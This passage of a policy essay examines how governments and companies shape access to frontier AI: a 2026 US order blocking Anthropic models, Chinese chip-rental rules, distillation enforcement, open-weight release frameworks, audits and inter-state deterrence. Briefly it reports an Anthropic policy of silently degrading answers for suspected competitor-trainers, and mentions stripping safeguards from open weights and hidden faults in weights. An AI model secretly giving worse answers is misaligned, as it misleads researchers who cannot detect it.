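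About 100 security experts signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders". On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

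By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, staff to help with it and a "significant" amount of computing power. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Relations had been poor before the order. In March the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*, 2026).

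### Corporate power and state power

Until that Friday afternoon, Anthropic had decided who could use its models and what they would refuse to do. Then one government department overruled the company by letter within hours. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

But the government's power was mostly the power to forbid. The order did not enable officials to retrain the models or run them for their own purposes, and they relied on Anthropic's engineers to fix the fault that worried them. A head of state who wanted exclusive access would have to go much further and take control of development. Davidson says in the interview that a company has exclusive access to its newest model by default, whereas the government has to intervene to get it.

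The case is therefore partly reassuring about the risk of a coup by a company, because it shows that the state can stop a company that operates openly and obeys the law. The state would have much more trouble with a company that hid its best model, or one whose systems the army could no longer do without. The case is less reassuring about the risk of a coup by a government, since officials also decided which organisations could have Mythos 5 back first. There is no sign that they did so for political ends, and early testing by a government is a sensible precaution. Still, testing lets the executive branch learn about new abilities before legislators or the public do. Forethought wants companies to share such information with the legislature too, including members of all major parties.

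Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the June order was none of these.

Customers abroad had no say in this. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, so almost every other country is in the same position. This is close to Orwell's picture of a few great powers, except that their customers can keep copies of open models, which are second best.

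The order could not affect copies of Kimi K2.7, which kept working. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, cited the shutdown as evidence that American models were unreliable, and saw its shares rise 33%. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as a partial safeguard against losing access. An open model would have kept a foreign hospital's software running through those 18 days, but it would not have replaced Mythos 5 for a security team that needed the strongest tool available.

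### Was holding back Mythos prudent?

The June order made an older argument harder to settle. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to Project Glasswing's partners in April, it could reasonably say that defenders needed a head start. But one company had also chosen who could use the most capable publicly known model, which is exclusive access in the ordinary sense.

Forethought's advice, written a year earlier, supports much of what Anthropic did. It recommends giving hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems and only later to everyone else. Forethought considers it worst for only one actor to have a dangerous ability. Anthropic was close to that position before April, when only its own staff had the model, and moved further from it with each group of partners it added. Project Glasswing had about 200 partners by the summer. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive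 Security* (2026) cites the American government's opposition to giving still more companies access, so at that point the government wanted access kept narrower than Anthropic did.

Forethought also asks for several independent parties to watch how people use such a model, because someone who finds a flaw can quietly exploit it instead of fixing it. Choosing 200 partners doesn't meet that condition, because they can check their own software but can't see what the developer or the other partners do with the model.

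Another difficulty is that withholding a model because of one dangerous ability also withholds its other abilities. Forethought wants skills in strategy and general analysis to spread as widely as possible, since a politician with sole access to superhuman advice could use it against all the others. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, it also held back everything else the model could do. Two months later, Fable 5 largely solved this problem, because the public got nearly the whole model and filters blocked the dangerous part. Developers of open models can't rely on filters, because users can remove them. The closest equivalent is to leave hacking material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

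Forethought warns that even if everyone had the same model, a few people could have a great advantage if only they could afford the chips to run it at full strength. This advantage may matter less for strategic advice than for other work, since thinking longer about a single question brings diminishing returns. It matters a lot for a campaign that wants to write to every voter individually.

The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic's complaint about the June order resembled the case against restrictions in the July letter on open models, which the company did not sign. Both objections are that a ban takes a tool away from people who follow the rules while others get the same abilities elsewhere. But selling access to a model is different from publishing its weights, as the article concedes, and a company can consistently want to do the first and not the second. The company, or a government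 that overrules it, would then still decide who can use the model.

### When a state keeps its best models secret

On 7 July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. According to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce was reportedly leading the talks, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Trivium thinks Beijing wants the kind of control that Washington had just used in its June order. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes a conflict between China's policy of spreading its models abroad and its growing concern about what they can do in a cyberattack.

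By August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw a compromise emerging in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. The evidence that Beijing is changing course is mixed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a conference in Shanghai, found that leaders of Chinese AI companies said they were under no government pressure to close their models. Tech Policy Press reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it presumably did not consider any of them an unacceptable risk. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November fits that reading. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* expects a mixture of open and closed models.

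If the strongest Chinese models did disappear from view, foreign governments would have to guess how good they were. A government that guessed too high would have a reason to rush its own systems into the army. Such a rush is one of the conditions under which Forethought expects safeguards to fail.

The effect inside the country could be worse. Davidson considers China and Russia at very high risk of an executive coup, or of rulers making their existing control permanent, because they have already taken half of the steps. These governments already have power over the courts, police and army, and a secret model would also give them AI that no one else could use. Foreign companies could refuse to sell them AI, but Davidson expects this would only delay them, since China can develop its own and sell it to other autocracies. Citizens could keep using open weights they had already downloaded,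 if they had the hardware and the police did not find it.

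## How do policies change the distribution?

Governments can slow the development of new open models, limit who uses them or give other people more computing power, but they can't take back weights that someone has already downloaded. An American rule about rented chips may slow open models more than any rule that targets them directly. Policies differ in whose capability, autonomy or resources they change, how long the change lasts, and how much they reduce safety or concentrate power.

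### Chips rented abroad

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In May 2026 it confirmed that the restrictions also cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to a law firm's note to clients, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). But a Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign data centre that had bought them legally. In early November, Moonshot was reported to be looking for Nvidia chips in Europe, which American law did not then prevent (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026).

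A rule that took effect on 19 November closed most of this gap. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

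12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

or about 0.04% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Data centres that operate as a single network count together. On paper, a Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be enough for small experiments or for running finished models, but not for a large training run.

The American government's stated aim in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) is to stop companies in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media use. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI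 chips in overseas data centres*). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Moonshot reacted within days by dropping a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the October price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, a Blackwell chip, that money would have rented about 2,200 of them for a year.

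The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

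Because the capability lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, slower releases lengthen it even if each new model is as good as before. Suppose every major release comes out 64 days behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and nobody else publishes a better open model in between. The average lag is then

- with a release every six months: 64 + 91 = 155 days, or about five months
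- with a release every twelve months: 64 + 183 = 247 days, or about eight months

Both figures would be shorter if they included other developers and smaller updates. But a developer with less compute would probably start more than 64 days behind, and the rule also affects the other Chinese developers.

The effect may be smaller than this, because scarcity also makes developers use resources more efficiently. For GLM-5.4, which came out on 23 November, Z.ai reused a 750-billion-parameter model that it already had. The company credits a new design with putting GLM-5.4 level with models three or four times its size.

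American policy has also changed direction before. In January 2026 the government went from presuming it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's older H200 chips to China to deciding case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that these exports may not exceed half of the computing power shipped to American customers. That limit is generous, but the number of licences the government grants matters more.

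Enforcement is also difficult. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If the accusation is true, the ban on sales failed to stop one of the industry's most closely watched companies.

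Data centres in Asia have been approaching American customers to replace the Chinese companies that can no longer rent their chips, The Business Times reports, and the price of renting a B300 has fallen by 7% since the end of October. Much of this computing power may therefore go to companies that already have the most. The rule gives defenders more time to prepare for each new open model, but it does so by weakening the developers who supply the best open models, including to people with no connection to China. The delay should last until China can make enough good chips of its own or the US government changes its policy again.

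### Action against distillation

In their September advisory, the three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is legal, and Kratsios has distinguished legitimate distillation from covert theft. The training is the same in both cases, so an investigator has to prove who was behind an account and what they did with the model's answers.

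A closed developer can check customers' identities, close suspicious accounts, hide its model's reasoning or sue. A government can share intelligence about the accounts or restrict trade with a company it believes responsible. But these accounts are hard to detect. The 24,000 that Anthropic called fraudulent in February averaged about 670 exchanges each, a number that a busy programmer could easily reach.

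Suppose a service has 100 million accounts and a detector that catches all 24,000 fraudulent ones but also flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag about 100,000 honest customers, so about four out of five flagged accounts would be innocent. Developers can do better by looking for accounts that share payment details or send similar prompts, but fraudulent users can respond by spreading their requests more thinly. Kratsios said that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

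Mistakes in applying a policy can also harm research. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen the model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competitor. Researchers objected, and the company reversed the policy. Unlike a customer who is blocked, a scientist wrongly flagged under such a policy would not know to switch to another model and might publish wrong results.

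There is now some evidence that defences against distillation work. Only one anonymous source told The Business Times that better safeguards were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay, and Z.ai did not immediately comment. But this suggests that losing access to American models' answers delays a leading Chinese developer by months, at least at first.

Enforcement has to happen before the answers leave the closed developer's servers. Once an open model has learned from those answers, anyone can distill the open model, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Kimi K2.5. Successful enforcement would slow future open models but not affect current ones. It would also slightly benefit people who want many independent systems, since open models that learn less from closed ones may share fewer blind spots with them.

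### Who decides whether a model may be open?

One approach, which Amodei favors, is to require tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and an AI executive, argues that governments must take part in the testing because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret. Testers would check whether a model could help a non-expert make a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, or make the work much easier for an expert.

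An open model and a closed model with the same abilities may get different results on the same safety test. The closed model's developer can pass by adding a filter that blocks dangerous answers, but people who have a model's weights can run it without the filter. A fair test of an open model therefore has to cover what it can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

Özcan and colleagues propose several levels of access. Most models would remain free to download. A model that exceeded an agreed danger threshold but was valuable to science could go only to researchers who had proved their identity, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could use it in a *sandbox*, an isolated system where they could experiment without getting the weights. For now, government safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests, because formal international standards take too long.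 Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might never qualify for open release.

One argument for common standards is that developers now reach opposite decisions about similar models. In 2025, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July, was free for anyone to download. General benchmarks don't measure this risk, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no outside body was responsible for checking.

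A single approved researcher can defeat restrictions on downloads by uploading a copy of the weights. If each of a thousand approved users has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. A sandbox avoids this risk but keeps users dependent on whoever operates it.

In November 2026 a developer of open models helped write rules for its own industry. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is the work of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It sorts models into three zones:

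- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have stripped of safeguards. The developer may publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra protection. The developer releases the model in stages or to approved users, or offers it through its own service while it considers publication.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a line for a danger such as biological weapons. The developer suspends the release.

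Developers are supposed to assess the worst version of an open model that a well-funded team could produce by training it further. Ordinary criminals don't need that team's skill, because someone else can remove the safeguards once and publish the result. An open model therefore becomes dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Z.ai and Concordia AI cite GLM-5.3, which went to security partners first, as an example of a staged release.

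Z.ai and Concordia AI also want scrutiny to depend on how far a model is from the closed frontier. A release that surpasses closed models would get the most demanding tests and an outside audit, while one well below them would get only a light check. They reason that an open model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. But a lag of a few months doesn't limit absolute ability. If the frontier keeps rising, a model six months behind it may be able to do things that no model could do a year earlier, and users of closed models still face filters and monitoring. The fixed red lines therefore matter more, and Z.ai and Concordia AI themselves warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

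They would also accept more capable models where society is more resilient, for example because organisations repair software quickly. This part of their method is harder to apply to weights that everyone can download. A country with good defences and one with hardly any would receive the same weights on the same day, so a developer would have to plan for the country with weaker defences.

Technical safeguards would make more models suitable for release. The evidence reviewed by Z.ai and Concordia AI favours removing dangerous material before training, as Moonshot did with hacking material. Removing knowledge from a trained model is much less reliable. Researchers have undone some of the best methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even a model that never learned a dangerous fact can use it if the user supplies documents that contain it.

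Mandatory testing gives governments the final say, Özcan and colleagues rely on safety institutes and shared standards, and the framework leaves the decision with the developer. Z.ai deserves some credit for writing down conditions under which it should not publish, but nobody can force it to follow them, and it loses customers and attention when it does.

### European rules and other countries' models

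The European Union's AI Act excuses openly licensed models from some of the paperwork it requires of general-purpose AI. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft or tampering. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release.

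The duties can also pass to whoever modifies a model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a person or company that significantly changes a model's abilities or risks becomes its legal provider. This works for a firm with European customers but does little about an anonymous user who uploads an altered copy, and the framework treats responsibility for harm from such copies as unsettled.

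European officials can fine a foreign company that sells in Europe, but they can't stop it from publishing weights elsewhere. If it decides to avoid the European market, Europeans can still download the files from another country. One permissive country is enough to make a model available everywhere. Suppose that five countries have developers able to build a certain model, and that each has an independent 90% chance of forbidding its release. The chance that all five forbid it is

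0.9^5 ≈ 59%

Policymakers can also intervene through hosting sites, which can remove a model or check who downloads it. These sites are based in different countries too, and the modified versions that other people upload often lack the original developer's restrictions.

Release rules for the most dangerous models therefore need international agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a narrow ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. States that agree on nothing else about AI might accept it, since a man-made pandemic would threaten all of them. Broader agreement looks much less likely. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open AI for the public without setting any conditions for advanced models, and neither the United States nor Britain signed.

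### Keeping Chinese models out of sensitive work

A government can also restrict who uses a model after its release. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies of all sizes were adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes the chairs' proposals to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. The chairs warn that removing the models later would take years.

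The security risk depends partly on how a company runs the model. If the company uses a service hosted in China, it sends its data there. If it runs the weights on its own machines, the developer sees none of that data, but the weights could still contain a hidden fault or bias that tests don't reveal. Banning the model from sensitive infrastructure makes more sense as protection against hidden faults and biases than against data leaks, which a company can prevent by hosting the model itself.

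The main objection to use restrictions is that attackers don't obey them. Amodei made this point in July against a ban covering all American businesses, and it applies equally to one covering contractors. The chairs' narrower proposal has a better defence, since it concerns what the government and its suppliers depend on, not what criminals can get. But it could still hurt defenders, because a power company under attack could not turn to GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help, as Hugging Face did.

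It could use Amazon's Ergo instead, but Ergo is weaker. A ban would also need to define "Chinese model". Many products contain a fine-tuned Chinese model under another name, and some American models were trained on Chinese models' answers. A strict definition could exclude much of the American open supply that the chairs want to encourage. The ban would affect capability only while American models stayed behind, but the cost of replacing and retesting software would be immediate.

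### Public computing power

The policies discussed so far take something away from someone, but governments and donors could instead pay for chips that independent researchers share. Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, calls for a "research commons", an institution that would give scientists from many organisations large-scale computing power, strong models and technical staff. He worries that researchers can now reach the frontier only by joining one of a few private companies, which then decide what those researchers may study and publish.

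Konwinski concedes that a commons would not match the largest companies' budgets, but he doesn't say how large its budget would be. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, using 100,000 H100s for a year would cost about $2.4 billion. Those chips would provide less than 6% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but they would cost nearly four times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on compute that year. A well-run commons of this size could probably build strong open models, but it could not run as many experiments or copies as the leaders.

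Its managers would have to choose between these uses. If they divided the chips equally among 500 research groups, each would get 200, which is plenty to examine or adapt models but too few to train a leading one. If they put most of the chips into one large model, the 500 groups would again depend on a small committee to decide whose ideas went into it.

Public compute has an advantage over publishing weights because its owner can withdraw it. The operator can see who is using the chips, refuse a dangerous project and stop a run that goes wrong. The operator could also let auditors test suspect models without relying on the company that built them. But whoever pays for a public compute commons can use the same powers against unwelcome research, so a commons that depends on one government adds less independence than one with several sponsors. A commons that publishes a very capable model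 also faces the same questions about release as Z.ai does.

### Audits of the largest companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

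The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in accounting. METR avoided this problem by taking no payment from Anthropic, but the company still decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

Audits don't change how many chips a company has or how good its model is. How much they help balance power depends on whether auditors can find out about unreleased models, see who inside the company can use them, and report problems to someone with the authority to act. Like early government testing, audits could strengthen the executive if the results go only to the company and the White House. The commitments are voluntary, so a company can withdraw when an audit becomes inconvenient, but it would have to explain itself to an administration that showed in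 June that it can shut a model down.

### Deterrence between states

No auditor can check a foreign government's secret project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will restrain one another by threatening sabotage, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. Fear of sabotage would discourage any state from trying to build such AI.

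They reject the idea of one government-led project that wins the race and keeps the lead, because rivals would see its data centres from space and would not wait to be dominated. They also think no company can realistically protect its models from the best foreign spies. They consider theft by a rival superpower less dangerous than the open release of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists are more likely than states to use such weapons.

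The proposal would therefore keep a few powerful states roughly equal and keep everyone else, including small groups, away from the most dangerous abilities. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. The chips could check their own location by timing signals from known points, and switch themselves off after crossing a forbidden border. These checks would expose smuggling, but they wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting a chip that stays in a permitted location.

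Deterrence requires states to judge what their rivals are doing, and this may be its greatest weakness. Suppose that a state expects to lose L if its rival gains dominance and to pay c for sabotage, including the risk of retaliation. If sabotage is certain to work, it is worthwhile when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the rival's project would succeed. If c is a tenth of L, the state has reason to attack as soon as it thinks p exceeds 10%. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could estimate the company's speed-up only roughly. A foreign intelligence service would know much less, and the same data centres also serve ordinary customers. It could easily attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

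Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce this danger by agreeing on rules about escalation, allowing inspections and building data centres far from cities. They suggest that AI systems could inspect a project and report only whether it complies, without revealing its secrets, but they call this speculative. Even if deterrence works, it protects states from each other, not citizens from a ruler who uses AI against them. It could also leave the world's strongest systems with the few governments that Orwell worried about.

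The policies affect different groups, and several of them work against each other:

| Policy | What it changes | How long it lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on renting chips | Slows Chinese developers' next models | Until China has enough chips or Washington changes course | Fewer new open models for everyone |
| Action against distillation | Slows some open models | While closed developers can detect it | Honest users blocked or misled |
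| Testing and tiered release | Keeps dangerous weights from small groups | Until one capable developer publishes | More power for whoever sets the tests |
| Bans on sensitive use | Limits what American contractors can run | While American open models are weaker | Worse tools for some defenders |
| Public compute | Gives independent researchers more resources | While the funding lasts | Billions of dollars a year |
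| Outside audits | Tells outsiders more about the leaders | While companies cooperate | False reassurance if auditors are weak |
| Deterrence and non-proliferation | Keeps a few states level and excludes others | While threats are credible | Risk of war, and power held by few states |
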